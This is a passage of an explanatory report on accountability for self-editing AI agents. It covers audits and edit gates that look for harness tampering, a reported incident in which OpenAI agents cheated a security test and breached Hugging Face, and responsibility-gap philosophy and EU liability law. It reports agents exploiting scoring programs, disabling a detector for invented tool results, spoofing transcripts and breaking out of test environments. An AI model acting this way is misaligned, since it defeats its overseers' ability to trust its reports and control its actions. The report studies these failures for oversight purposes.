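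Wang and colleagues then used Luna to audit files researchers had released from real runs. These included runs of ADAS, the archive search by Hu and colleagues, and ScientistOne, a research system whose agents edit their workspace but do not evolve their own harness. An iteration counts as flagged if Luna reported at least one finding in it.

| System | Iterations flagged | Findings per iteration | Harmless edits per iteration that would give the same rate through false flags alone |
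|---|---|---|---|
| ADAS | 84.6% | 1.12 | 29 |
| Hyperagents | 73.6% | 0.94 | 20 |
| Darwin Gödel Machine | 63.1% | 1.18 | 15 |
| ScientistOne | 29.6% | 0.31 | 5 |
| AFlow | 18.3% | 0.18 | 3 |

The last column is a calculation from Luna's false-flag rate, not a result from the paper.

### How far to trust the flags

A false-flag rate of 6.3% sounds low, but one iteration can contain many edits. Suppose an iteration contains ten harmless edits and Luna's errors are independent. The chance of at least one false flag is then

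1 − (1 − 0.063)¹⁰ ≈ 0.48

An auditor with this error rate would flag nearly half of such iterations even if no agent tampered with anything. At 15 edits, the chance of a false flag is about 62%, close to the rate for the Darwin Gödel Machine. Wang and colleagues say that real changes often span many edits in several files, so false flags could account for a large share of the findings.

The calculation assumes that Luna's errors are independent, which may not be true. Luna processes a whole change at once, so an error on one edit may affect its judgement of the next. Its average for ADAS also fits poorly with independent errors. If 1.12 false flags per iteration fell at random, about a third of the iterations would have none, but Luna left only 15.4% unflagged. Something that recurs across iterations probably triggered the flags. It could be real tampering or an ordinary coding habit that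 Luna wrongly flags every time.

Luna's error rate on ordinary edits may also differ from 6.3%. The true rate could be lower, because the planted harmless edits had to resemble tampering and so may be harder to judge than most real edits. But the test counted false flags only on those planted edits, and Luna might also wrongly flag other kinds of edit found in real code. None of the test cases came from ADAS or ScientistOne, so Luna's error rate on those systems is even less certain. Luna also missed a quarter of the planted tampering, which would make the reported rates of tampering too low.

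Wang and colleagues checked a subset of the test cases by hand and inspected a sample of Luna's predictions. They leave the details to supplementary material and do not report in the main paper how many of the findings in real runs a person confirmed. A more convincing test would have programmers judge a random sample of flagged and unflagged iterations without knowing which had been flagged.

The audit also uses a broad definition. In ADAS, 42% of the findings concern how the harness runs an agent, and some of these may be closer to careless programming than to interference with a score, so it would be wrong to say that 84.6% of the iterations involved cheating. The audit is stronger evidence that some tampering occurs in these systems than it is for any particular rate. The Darwin Gödel Machine's own experiment had already shown that some occurs.

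The results on persistence are useful even if the counts are too high. Wang and colleagues traced the ancestry of the best agent in each run. In the Darwin Gödel Machine and Hyperagents, findings from the first ten iterations often remained in the final agent after 80 to 100 iterations. The final agents carried an average of 3.5 and 5.2 findings respectively. AFlow's carried 0.3, but its runs lasted at most 20 iterations, so findings had less time to accumulate. A false flag on an early edit persists in the same way as a true one. Still, selection by score does not reliably remove a questionable edit once it is in the code, so an auditor who reads only the latest change can miss a problem introduced many iterations earlier.

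Wang and colleagues could not trace ancestry in ADAS because the released files lacked the information needed to link each agent to its parents. This may be partly because a new design in ADAS has no single parent, so a useful lineage would have to record which earlier designs it drew on. But missing records are also common in research code. *Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) examined 24 systems that automate research and found that 83% released their code, but only 38% released the random seeds or execution traces needed to reproduce a run.

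Wang and colleagues report that 30% of the findings for the Darwin Gödel Machine concerned recording, the largest share for any of the systems. If even some of these findings are genuine, an agent that can edit its own logging code should not be the only source of evidence about itself.

### Gates that an edit must pass

A gate is meant to block a bad edit before the agent adopts it, whereas an audit finds the edit afterwards. *HarnessX* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with such a gate, in which a language model proposes changes to a harness and ordinary program code accepts or rejects them.

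Each proposed edit comes with a manifest that lists the components it changes, the effect it should have, and the tasks that should get better or worse. In a second step, the language model also reviews and ranks the proposals. The gate then checks that the manifest is complete and the new code runs, and applies a regression test that rejects any edit that causes a previously solved task to fail. HarnessX stores the reasons for each rejection. Every accepted edit has a rollback target, an earlier version the system can return to.

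The manifest is more useful to an investigator than an ordinary code comment because it contains a prediction that can turn out to be wrong. In one run on simulated household tasks, 80% of the predicted changes in results came true in the third round and none did in the seventh. An investigator could see from those figures that the model could no longer predict what its edits would do.

The gate failed on a customer-service test about telecoms. For five rounds in a row, the system added a reminder to the agent's instructions. The agent's compliance with the rules rose from 89.5% to 100%, then slipped to 94.7% as the reminders began to conflict. A sixth reminder lowered it to 80.7%. According to Chen, Lu and colleagues, no single edit had broken the regression test. The reviewing model had identified the previous five edits as being of the same kind, but it approved the sixth because the earlier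 predictions had mostly been accurate.

The regression test missed the decline because it gave the agent two attempts at each task and counted the task as solved if either succeeded. If the agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, it passes with probability

1 − (1 − p)²

At p = 0.9, the agent has a 99% chance of passing. If an edit lowers p to 0.7, the chance is still 91%, so the test will usually miss a substantial decline. Several edits can each weaken the agent a little before the test records a failure. It would help to run more attempts per task and to compare each new version with one from several rounds earlier as well as its immediate predecessor, though both would cost more.

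The telecoms agent recovered by the ninth round, after the system replaced the accumulated reminders. An agent using GPT-5.4 did not recover on GAIA, a test of multi-step research questions. Its score peaked at 73.8% in the fourth round and had fallen to 49.5% by the fifteenth, with the gate operating throughout. Keeping several versions of the harness and sending each task to the version that had done best on similar ones gave a final score of 87.4%. A shop that used this approach would have several refund agents at once, so its log would have to record which one served each customer.

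Passing the gate is also weak evidence that an improvement is real. Another edit in the GAIA experiments raised the score from 74.8% to 79.6%, but only a later reading of the traces showed that the agent had passed some of the newly solved tasks by exploiting the scoring program. Chen, Lu and colleagues also measured every gain on the tasks that the system had practised on. HarnessX can require a person's approval for risky edits, but they did not use that feature, so their experiments test only the automatic part of the gate and do not show whether a human reviewer would have stopped the sixth reminder.

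### Reconstructing the Hugging Face attack

The best-documented attempt to use records to reconstruct what agents did followed the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. OpenAI published its technical report on the same day as the outside investigation by METR and Redwood Research. The reports are 37 and 91 pages long, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026).

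Much of the sequence of events is clear from the records. METR found that within four hours the agents developed a way of cheating that worked throughout ExploitGym, the security test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scoring program to accept it. noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, a summary by an outside company, counts more than 70,000 messages between the agents and says 700 of them took part in the attack. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) identifies the main model as an internal research model of about the same scale as GPT-5.6 Sol.

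It was harder to establish why the agents did it. In July, Fortune (2026), drawing on Hugging Face's own report, described agents searching the company's datasets for answers to the test. According to noze's summary, METR concluded a month later that the agents mainly wanted to understand how the scoring program worked. A record of which files an agent opened could fit either motive. The investigators at OpenAI had more evidence because they could also study the agents' reasoning and messages, but by noze's account, 7% of the transcripts they examined were spoofed.

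The outside investigators also had little opportunity to find out where the behaviour came from. OpenAI traces it to May, more than two months before the attack, as CyberScoop's *OpenAI: Agent behavior that led to Hugging Face intrusion formed in May* reports. Fortune writes that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to examine only the events of 7 to 13 July, while METR gives the dates as 26 June to 13 July. By either account, the period under review began after the behaviour had emerged. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR wants future investigators to ask whether particular training runs reinforced the misbehaviour and whether the developer's remedies would address the cause. METR acknowledges that this could take weeks or months, while its own team had six days.

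Even finding out whose agents they were took some time. Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, recounts that OpenAI learned it was responsible when it asked for some credentials to be revoked and discovered that they already had been. An identifier of the kind Chan and colleagues propose might have shortened the search, if the agents had carried one and not removed it.

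Records are also of little use if nobody acts on them. Before OpenAI's models reached Hugging Face, the company missed or failed to act on several signs that they were breaking out of their test environments, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026). The contents page of OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* states that the guardrails OpenAI uses in its products would have identified the incident as unsafe. The company plans better monitoring and a centralised process for responding to incidents.

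The terms of access affect how far readers can rely on the investigation. METR states that, apart from the removals noted in its report, OpenAI removed no information that was important to the conclusions. That is reassuring about what the investigators saw, but OpenAI chose the period they examined. One reader of *Brief independent investigation of agents behavior*, the version posted on the forum LessWrong, called the terms extremely restrictive and wanted a neutral party to have the kind of access that the US agency for transport accidents has, by law if necessary. In Bovens's terms, METR could ask questions and publish a judgement, but it needed permission from the company it was judging.

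### Privacy, storage and the limits of human review

Complete records can become too long for people to read. One round of HarnessX on 103 tasks generated about 10 million tokens of traces, or roughly 7.5 million words, which would take a person 500 hours to read at 250 words a minute. HarnessX has a language model condense the traces to about 10,000 tokens, which a person could read in half an hour, but the reader then relies on the model to keep the important parts.

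An automated auditor can also reduce the reading by directing people to suspicious edits. Suppose one edit in a hundred is tampering and the auditor performs as Luna did in the tests. Among 1,000 edits, it would find seven or eight of the ten bad ones and also flag about 62 harmless ones, so only about one flag in nine would be genuine. That is still much less reading than checking every edit, but a reviewer who has dismissed eight false alarms in a row may not look carefully at the next flag.

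Jenkins and colleagues argue that a person in the loop provides real oversight only if they can intervene, understand the situation and have the authority to act, and if there is a procedure to follow. A night-shift employee who approves the refund agent's edits by clicking a button may meet none of these conditions. The log would still record a human approval, so an auditor should also check how long the employee spent on each edit and how often they rejected one.

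Detailed logs threaten the privacy of the people they are meant to protect. If a customer explains that she is returning the headphones late because she was in hospital, a log built for exact replay will store that message along with her order history. Jenkins and colleagues call this a paradox of traceability, because the records that make an agent accountable can become a form of surveillance. They suggest layered audit trails that give different people different access. The customer's lawyer might see every entry about her case, while an auditor looking for unfair treatment might see all the cases without names.

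Deletion is also a problem, because removing the hospital message from a hash-chained log breaks the chain. One solution is to store the message elsewhere and put only its hash in the chain. The shop can then delete the message and still show that nobody has altered the rest of the log, although an auditor can no longer read what the agent was told. Nian and colleagues mention cryptographic methods of this general kind as a promising direction, but have not established which would keep enough detail for an audit.

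Storage costs grow with use. Nakajima notes that ActiveGraph cannot yet compress an old log and must replay a run of a million events in full. A shop could save space by keeping complete records only for important cases, and Jenkins and colleagues propose retention rules that separate routine data from evidence a regulator might need. But a refusal looks routine until the customer complains, so the shop would have to keep the full record of every refusal, and a copy of the agent that made it, for at least as long as customers can challenge the decision.

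## Who is responsible for what a learning agent does

Suppose the shop kept every record, so an investigator can see which version of the agent refused the woman with the headphones, what data it had and which edit led to the refusal. It might still be unfair to blame anyone. Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that learning machines would cause this kind of harm, for which no person could justly be held responsible.

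### The argument of 2004

Matthias starts from ordinary machines. A manual describes what a machine will do, and an operator who uses the machine as described accepts responsibility for the results. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. Someone who burns down his house with a candle has himself to blame, but if the candle explodes, the blame goes to its maker. In each case responsibility follows control. In outline, the argument about learning machines runs as follows:

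1. A person is responsible for an outcome only if she knew the relevant facts and could freely choose between suitable alternatives.
2. When a machine keeps learning in use, neither its maker nor its operator can predict or control its particular actions well enough to meet that condition.
3. So there are harms for which nobody is responsible.

In one of Matthias's examples, an elevator that learns its building's traffic patterns leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer supplied the learning method, and the elevator then changed its own settings to suit the building. Even a mathematical proof that waiting times would eventually reach a minimum would not have let the manufacturer predict this wait. Nor can the manufacturer remove all such errors, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some.

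Matthias thinks society won't give up learning machines, since simpler ones can't do the same work. Continuing to blame makers and operators as before would mean punishing them for things outside their control. He mostly treats moral and legal responsibility together, which makes the responsibility gap look wider than it may be, since a shop, for example, can owe a customer money without deserving blame.

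He makes two significant concessions in footnotes. The first is that a manufacturer may be responsible for selling such an elevator without a proper warning. In the second, about a program that diagnoses lung cancer where no specialist is available, he describes society as choosing a risky technology because the benefits outweigh the risks. Much of the later debate is about how widely these concessions apply.

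Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied similar reasoning to autonomous weapons that commit what would normally be war crimes. He found that neither the designers, the commanding officer nor the machine itself could satisfactorily be held responsible, and concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

In *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, Friedman sorts people who reply to the argument by whether they deny the gap, accept it without much concern, or accept it and worry about it. They also differ in which step of the argument they reject.

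### Blame for choosing to deploy

The shop may have been unable to predict this refusal, but it chose to use an agent whose refusals it couldn't predict. A driver who falls asleep has no control over his car, but people still blame him for driving while exhausted. *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) makes much the same point about a commander who knowingly sends an unpredictable system on a mission in which it kills civilians. This reply doesn't dispute either premise, but it rejects the inference because someone who lacks control at the moment of harm can still be responsible because of an earlier choice.

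The reply also raises the question of how detailed foresight has to be. Suppose the shop's tests show that the agent wrongly refuses 2% of valid requests, and the shop expects 3,000 valid requests a week. It can then foresee about 60 wrong refusals a week, although it can't say whose. Matthias seems too quick to dismiss such figures on the grounds that a statistic is no guarantee against errors. A factory that knows its fumes will make about 60 people ill can't excuse itself by saying that it didn't know which people. Likewise, the shop knows enough to owe its customers at least an easy way to appeal.

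However, the reply works only if deploying the agent was wrong. If the shop tested carefully, warned its customers and found that human staff had made more mistakes, it may have chosen well, and then there is no earlier fault to blame it for. The philosopher Seumas Miller argues that even self-learning weapons may be acceptable to use under some restricted conditions, despite being unpredictable. If he is right, using a refund agent can hardly be harder to justify.

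### Control by command and by specification

Other replies reject the premise that people lack control. In *Responsibility for Killer Robots*, Himmelreich (2019) reconstructs the argument as it applies to weapons and finds that it assumes commanders have no control over whether the weapons inflict harm. Himmelreich disputes that assumption and takes steps towards the more general view that superiors can be morally responsible because they are in command.

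The manager of a complaints desk is in a similar position. She can't predict every decision her staff will make, but she chooses whom to put there, what to tell them and when to remove them. The comparison fails in one respect, because an employee who refuses a valid claim out of spite takes some of the blame herself, which an agent can't do. If the manager's share stays the same, nobody takes the rest of the blame that people feel is due. An overview article, *Responsibility Gaps*, defines a gap as a mismatch between the responsibility that leading theories can assign and the amount that people strongly feel is due. By this definition, there can be a gap even when somebody is partly responsible.

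People also control a learning agent through its specification, the set of choices they make before learning starts. Gilbert and colleagues point out that designers decide whether a system observes people's behaviour, and that choosing a reward often amounts to making public policy. A person who decides what an agent will maximise has considerable control over it, even without choosing any of its actions.

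Whether that is enough control depends on how closely the harm is connected to the specification. If the shop's reward subtracts every payment, any sensible manager could expect unfair refusals. Goblins in OpenAI's chatbots were a less obvious result of rewarding a nerdy personality. And when an agent keeps learning from its customers, their reactions also shape what it does. Matthias describes the maker's influence as shrinking while the operating environment's influence grows. So this reply covers the harms that a specification makes likely, which may well be most of the serious ones, but not the unexpected ones.

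### Risks that people already accept

Bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions, and people don't insist on finding a culprit. In *Just War and Robots' Killings* (2016), Simpson and Müller argue that learning machines are no different. As Santoni de Sio and Mecacci summarise the argument, Simpson and Müller accept that some harms will have no culprit but deny that this is a moral problem, provided that society meets its obligations to reduce the total risk from the technology and to minimise the risk to each person involved. The tolerated rate of failure must be as low as technology allows.

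The obligation to each person does real work. Suppose the shop's human staff wrongly refused 5% of valid requests from every kind of customer. The agent wrongly refuses 1% of valid requests from returning customers, who make 90% of them, and 9% of those from new customers. The overall rate is then

0.9 × 1% + 0.1 × 9% = 1.8%

A manager who counted only total errors would be pleased, although the error rate for new customers has almost doubled. Simpson and Müller's standard would require the shop to do something about the 9%.

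Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object that the comparison with bridges assumes what is in dispute, because nobody has yet settled what precautions are reasonable for a learning system. They also worry that experts would set the threshold to suit themselves. In medical negligence, courts have moved away from relying only on doctors' opinions of good practice, partly because those opinions could reflect the profession's interests. Also, if the agent is opaque, the shop may never discover the 9%.

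These are good reasons to be careful about who sets the threshold and on what evidence. They don't refute the point that an accident that is nobody's fault can be morally acceptable, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some are.

### Gaps that do no harm, or some good

Peter Königs, in *Artificial Intelligence and Responsibility Gaps* (2022), challenges those who worry about responsibility gaps to show when they occur and why they would matter. He argues that even if Matthias's conclusion is true, it need not trouble us much.

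Santoni de Sio and Mecacci's reasons for concern partly answer this. People who expect to escape blame have less incentive to prevent harm, victims may find it harder to get compensation, and people who want someone punished may settle on a scapegoat. But other arrangements might also prevent these consequences. The shop could compensate every customer it wrongly refuses, whoever was at fault, and a large enough bill would give it a reason to improve the agent. This would not provide a moral judgement, and people disagree about how much that judgement matters once the customers have been paid.

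Danaher (2022), in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps*, goes further and welcomes some gaps. He is concerned with tragic choices, where every option involves a moral loss, such as when a doctor has two dying patients and one ventilator. People cope by persuading themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, leaving it to somebody else, or making it and living with the psychological consequences. Delegating the choice to a machine could be less harmful than delegating it to a person, because no colleague has to carry the burden. But people only gain that advantage if they accept that nobody is responsible for the machine's choice.

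This argument is plausible for ventilators, but it doesn't apply to the shop, because refunding a pair of headphones isn't a tragic choice. Danaher says only that gaps are sometimes welcome, and a company would be abusing the argument if it called its awkward decisions tragic in order to hand them to a machine.

Tigard, by contrast, argues in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* that technology does not create such a gap. He describes moral responsibility as a flexible practice that can adapt to new technologies, which casts doubt on the premise that responsibility always requires the same knowledge and control. *Responsibility gaps and technology* (2024) likewise attributes the problem to how people think about responsibility rather than to any advanced machine.

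One way to adapt the practice is for the relevant people to voluntarily take on some responsibility for things they are not to blame for. Nyholm and Lang propose this in an article with Jennifer Blumenthal-Barby on opaque AI in healthcare, where they accept that the gaps are real and morally serious. *Can we bridge AI's responsibility gap at will?* examines whether someone could do this simply by declaring it. In the refund case, such a declaration would be worth something if the manager then had to explain the refusal, apologise and change the agent. But the shops that most need to make it are probably the least likely to volunteer.

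### Four kinds of gap

Some of the disagreement arises because "responsibility" has several meanings. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci distinguish four of them and argue that Matthias addressed only culpability.

| Gap | What is missing | A remedy that can leave it open |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone whom others can fairly blame for a wrong | An explanation that nobody could have had before the harm |
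| Moral accountability | People who can explain their own decisions to those affected | Automatic compensation for every wrong refusal |
| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to a public forum | An explanation tool that only a private contractor may use |
| Active responsibility | People who recognise a duty to prevent harm and can act on it | A fine that the company can easily afford |

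A gap in moral accountability can occur even when nothing has gone wrong. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci give the example of a doctor who uses an AI system to make a diagnosis and can't explain the diagnosis to her patient. If the diagnosis is correct, there is nobody to blame, but the patient still lacks an explanation.

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci use Bovens's definition of public accountability, in which an actor must answer to a forum, and apply it to public bodies. This would cover a welfare office that used a learning agent to decide claims, but not a private shop that used the same agent. In welfare offices, discretion used to belong to the case workers who met claimants. Software has shifted much of it to programmers and data analysts, often at private companies, whose work the public seldom sees. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of contractors for American states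 who could not or would not explain mistakes in systems that allocated welfare benefits.

Active responsibility concerns duties before any harm occurs. A manager may neglect hers because she believes that she benefits the public by making shopping easier, and that somebody else is responsible for her product's effects on people's privacy or well-being. Telling her about her duty would help, but it would not help a manager who already knows her duty and lacks the training or the courage to resist pressure from above.

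These distinctions explain why Santoni de Sio and Mecacci consider explainable AI insufficient and not always necessary. An explanation found afterwards does not mean that anyone could have prevented the harm, and a manager who releases a system knowing it is unpredictable can deserve blame even if nobody ever explains what it did. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci have a similar reservation about compensating victims without finding fault, which would get the woman her money but could draw attention away from the people who should have prevented the refusal.

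### Many hands and the nearest human

Two older problems look like Matthias's gap but have different causes.

The problem of many hands arises when many people each contribute a little to a harm. Bovens and the political theorist Dennis Thompson described it in large organisations, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to software in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). One of her examples is the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. Programming errors, inadequate testing and overconfidence in the machine all contributed, so no single person's mistake accounted for the deaths. The machine did not use learned behaviour. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci accordingly argue that AI did not create the culpability gap, although it adds contributors and makes their work more opaque.

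We can separate the two problems by asking whether one person who had done all the work, and knew everything the contributors knew between them, could have foreseen the harm. If she could have, the difficulty in the real case comes from dividing the work. If not, the case fits Matthias's argument.

Madeleine Clare Elish's *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) compares human operators to a car's crumple zone, the part that absorbs the force of a crash. People wrongly blame the operator nearest to an accident, although she had little control over the system. This protects the reputation of the technology and its makers.

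In 2018 an Uber test car running in automated mode killed a pedestrian in Arizona after its sensing system failed. The legal process treated the operator on board as the person in control, because she could have intervened and did not. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci find this too simple. Uber had chosen to test features that were not yet safe on public roads, and Arizona's authorities had allowed such tests to attract technology companies. They think both Uber and the authorities deserve some of the blame, at least on the face of it, and owe the victim's relatives and the public an explanation.

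An apparent gap in responsibility can create a moral crumple zone. If nobody suitable is available to blame, it is convenient to blame an employee whose name appears in the log.

### Meaningful human control

Santoni de Sio and Mecacci propose designing systems so that fewer responsibility gaps arise. Their proposal draws on the idea of meaningful human control, which began in discussions of autonomous weapons. Many people agreed that humans should keep such control but did not agree on what it was. In 2018, Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave it a philosophical definition with two conditions.

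The tracking condition requires a system to respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people, and to the relevant facts. The system includes the people and the organisation as well as the machine, so a human who notices what the machine misses can satisfy the condition, and nobody has to program moral values into the software.

The tracing condition requires that, for each relevant action, at least one person involved in the design, development or use of the system knows enough about what it can and can't do, understands that others may rightly hold her responsible for it, and is able to live up to that role. The same person must meet all these requirements, so it is not enough for an engineer to have the knowledge while a manager has the sense of duty.

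Tracing requires less than Matthias does. A person can know a machine's limits without being able to predict each thing it will do, just as a dog's owner can know that it bites strangers without knowing whom it will bite next. If knowing the limits is enough for responsibility, much of the gap disappears, but if responsibility requires foreseeing the particular act, a system could meet both conditions and still leave a gap.

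The definition doesn't specify how much knowledge is enough, or whose reasons count when the shop wants fewer payouts and its customers want fair treatment. An agent that tracked only the wish for profit could be under somebody's control and still treat customers badly. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that further work has to establish how far the approach can close the four gaps.

### One refusal with several makers

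Suppose again that the shop's 30-day limit runs from delivery, so the woman applied on day 29 and was entitled to her money. The shop rents a language model from one company and a harness from another. The harness comes with an automated search that rewrites the harness to improve its score. The seventh version has a new check that refuses orders more than 30 days after purchase.

| Contributor | What it settled | What it knew and did not know |
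|---|---|---|
| Model maker | How readily the model obeys a check when a customer objects | The model's general weaknesses, but not the shop's policy |
| Harness builder | Which data the search could use, including purchase dates but not delivery dates | That the search could add checks, but not when this shop starts counting |
| Shop | The score, which rewards closed complaints and subtracts payments | Its policy, but not what the seventh version contained |
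| Customer | The wording of her complaint, which didn't mention the delivery date | When the headphones arrived, but not that the agent lacked the date |
| Automated search | The check itself | Only the scores, code and logs it had as inputs |

This is mostly a case of many hands, not one in which nobody is responsible. If one person had done the work of the model maker, the harness builder and the shop, she would have known that the refund period starts on delivery, that the search had only purchase dates, and that the score favoured refusals. She could have foreseen wrong refusals of this kind. Both the builder and the shop made mistakes they could have avoided. The customer did nothing wrong, since she had no reason to think that the shop didn't know when it had delivered her order.

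There would be a real culpability gap if the facts were different. Suppose the search had the delivery dates, the score heavily penalised wrong refusals, and the shop tested the winning version on thousands of past requests, but the agent still refused this woman because of an odd combination of phrases in her complaint. Even the person who knew everything could not have foreseen that. Like the collapse of a well-built bridge, the refusal would be nobody's fault. The shop would owe her a refund and an explanation of its precautions, but it would not deserve blame.

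In the original case, suppose also that a night-shift employee approved the seventh version by clicking a button, and that hers is the only human name attached to the change. If she had two minutes to decide, no training in code and no real power to refuse, blaming her would make her a "moral crumple zone", a person who takes the blame for a system she had little control over.

The shop can test the tracking condition by changing the delivery date in the woman's case from 29 days ago to 40 days ago and checking whether the decision changes. The decision would stay the same because the agent doesn't have the delivery date, so the system doesn't respond to the shop's reason for granting refunds. Having a person check the delivery date before each refusal would fix this without changing the agent.

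The tracing condition fails too, since no one in the table understood both the new check and the shop's duty to its customers. The shop could appoint a manager who knows what data the agent lacks, reviews every new version and has the authority to reject it. It would then be fair to blame her if she approved a bad one.

Ordinary logs wouldn't be enough to identify the people whose choices contributed to the refusal. Nian and colleagues describe responsibility in a running agent as a chain that may lead from a user to an agent, then to a skill, a tool and an outside service. They consider it largely an open problem to trace who caused an outcome along such a chain. Even a complete chain would start on the afternoon of the refusal, but the shop chose its score and the builder left out the delivery dates weeks earlier. The investigator would also need the lineage of the harness and a record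 of who set up the search.

### What automated design adds to the argument

In genetic programming, simulated evolution produces the programs. Matthias wrote that the designer thereby creates "a machine that programs itself". He described these programs as an extra layer between the programmer and the product, and thought the programmer lost even the minimal control she has over a neural network.

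He overlooked the power to decide what counts as success. In his own example of a simpler evolutionary method, virtual organisms find their way through a maze, and people chose the rule that those that keep hitting the walls die out. Today's harness searches also depend on tasks and scores that people choose. These choices connect the shop to the refusal, even though nobody there wrote the check.

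The 2004 argument is weaker for automated design than for the elevator in two respects. Matthias's programmers could not check what their machines had learned, but a harness is ordinary code, and the shop could have read the new check in a minute, so its ignorance was partly its own doing. Matthias also thought that useful machines would have to keep learning while they worked, but a search can finish before the first customer arrives, so the shop has time to freeze the winning version and test it. He added that society can't do without learning machines. A shop can still decide refunds without an agent that redesigns itself.

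The argument is stronger when an agent rewrites itself while in use. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci say that learning systems that reprogram themselves may be incompatible with meaningful human control, because it may no longer be possible to show that the new program responds to people's reasons. Such an agent can also damage the evidence its owners rely on, as one version of the Darwin Gödel Machine did when it disabled the detector for invented tool results. After enough edits, the owners may not know what the agent will do or what it has already done.

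Even then, somebody decided to let the agent edit itself, and that decision becomes harder to excuse as people learn how such agents fail. A shop whose agent stopped logging complaints might fairly claim that nobody had thought of it, unless researchers had already published such a case when the shop gave its agent that freedom. OpenAI would also struggle to claim that the attack on Hugging Face was a complete surprise, since it had missed or failed to act on several warning signs beforehand. Matthias's second premise depends on what makers and operators can predict, and each published failure helps them predict more.

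## What the law requires when a system learns

A court has to decide who is responsible for a loss, because somebody has to bear it. The person who suffered the loss can usually argue either that a company was careless or that its product was defective. Carelessness depends on what a reasonable company would have foreseen, and a defect traditionally depends on the state of the product when the company sold it. Both tests are hard to apply to a system that learns, because its maker can reply that nobody could have foreseen what the system would learn and that it had no defect when it was sold.

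### Defects that appear after the sale

Under rules from 1985, a producer in Europe could avoid liability by showing that a defect probably arose after the sale. The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024), known as the new Product Liability Directive, replaces those rules for products that companies place on the market or put into service after 8 December 2026. Earlier products stay under the 1985 rules. The directive's original text and the European Parliament's summary, *Liability for defective products*, give the date as 9 December, but the EU corrected the directive in May 2026.

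To establish liability under the new Directive, an injured person must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the company was careless. "Product" now expressly includes software. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. Courts must take all the circumstances into account, including the effect of "any ability to continue to learn or acquire new features" after the sale. A company therefore can't treat what its product learns after the sale as separate from the product it sold.

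The manufacturer can still avoid liability by proving that the defect probably did not exist at the time of sale. But this exemption does not apply if the defect comes from software within the manufacturer's control. Control covers any modification that the manufacturer makes, authorises or consents to, and a manufacturer that can supply software updates also has control. Many commercial agents receive updates over the internet, so their manufacturers may seldom benefit from the exemption. It is less clear whether an agent's edit to its own code counts as a modification that the manufacturer authorised. A court could well decide that a manufacturer that built an agent to edit itself consented to the edits, but no court has yet ruled on this under the new Directive.

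Another exemption applies if the company proves that nobody could have discovered the defect, given the state of scientific and technical knowledge. The test is objective, so it is not enough that the company's own engineers didn't know about the defect. The relevant period also includes the time when the product was under the manufacturer's control, so the company has reason to follow research after the sale. Published failures, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine's disabled detector, will make this exemption harder to use. Member states can keep existing laws that deny companies this exemption, or deny it for particular kinds of product, so courts in two countries could reach different verdicts about the same agent.

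The Directive covers only death and injury, including medically recognised psychological harm; damage to property, except the product itself and property used only for work; and the loss of data not used professionally. A refused refund is none of these, so the woman with the headphones would have to rely on her contract with the shop and on other consumer law.

### Getting hold of the evidence

Someone with a covered loss has to prove the defect, the damage and the causal link between them. For an agent that learns, most of the evidence is on the company's computers. The Directive therefore lets a claimant who has made a plausible case ask the court to order disclosure of relevant evidence. The order has to be necessary and proportionate, and the court can take steps to keep trade secrets confidential. The court can also require the company to present the evidence in an easily understandable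 way, so handing over only the model's weights would probably not be enough.

The court must presume that the product was defective if the company fails to disclose the evidence, if the claimant shows that the product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of damage, or if an obvious malfunction caused the damage during ordinary use. Once the claimant has established a defect, the court also presumes that the defect caused the damage if such defects typically cause damage of that kind.

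The most important presumption for learning systems helps claimants who, even after disclosure, face excessive difficulty proving a defect or causal link because of technical or scientific complexity. If such a claimant shows that the defect or causal link is likely, the court presumes it. She doesn't have to explain what happened inside a neural network, but she does need some evidence of likelihood. Running the agent again with one fact changed would help provide that evidence. The company can rebut any of these presumptions.

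### Duties before any harm occurs

The Directive helps people only after something has gone wrong. The European Union's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2024) imposes duties beforehand, and those most relevant to learning apply to systems it classes as high-risk. The National Law Review's list of these systems includes AI used in employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The list covers a bank's system for deciding who gets a loan, but not a shop's refund agent.

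Suppose such a system keeps learning from the loans it grants. Under the Act, the company that developed it is the provider and the bank is the deployer. The system must be able to log events automatically throughout its lifetime, including events that help identify risks or substantial modifications. The provider and the bank must each keep the logs they control for at least six months.

The provider must also make the system transparent enough for the bank to interpret its output and use it properly. The instructions must cover the system's accuracy, its known risks, how to read its logs and any changes planned in advance. This information goes to the bank, not to the applicants. However, people significantly affected by certain high-risk decisions have a separate right under the AI Act to ask the deployer to explain the system's role and the main elements of the decision.

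The provider has to design the system so that the people overseeing it can understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to trust a machine automatically, override its output and stop it. The bank has to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The night-shift employee who approved a new version of the refund agent in two minutes would fall well short of this standard.

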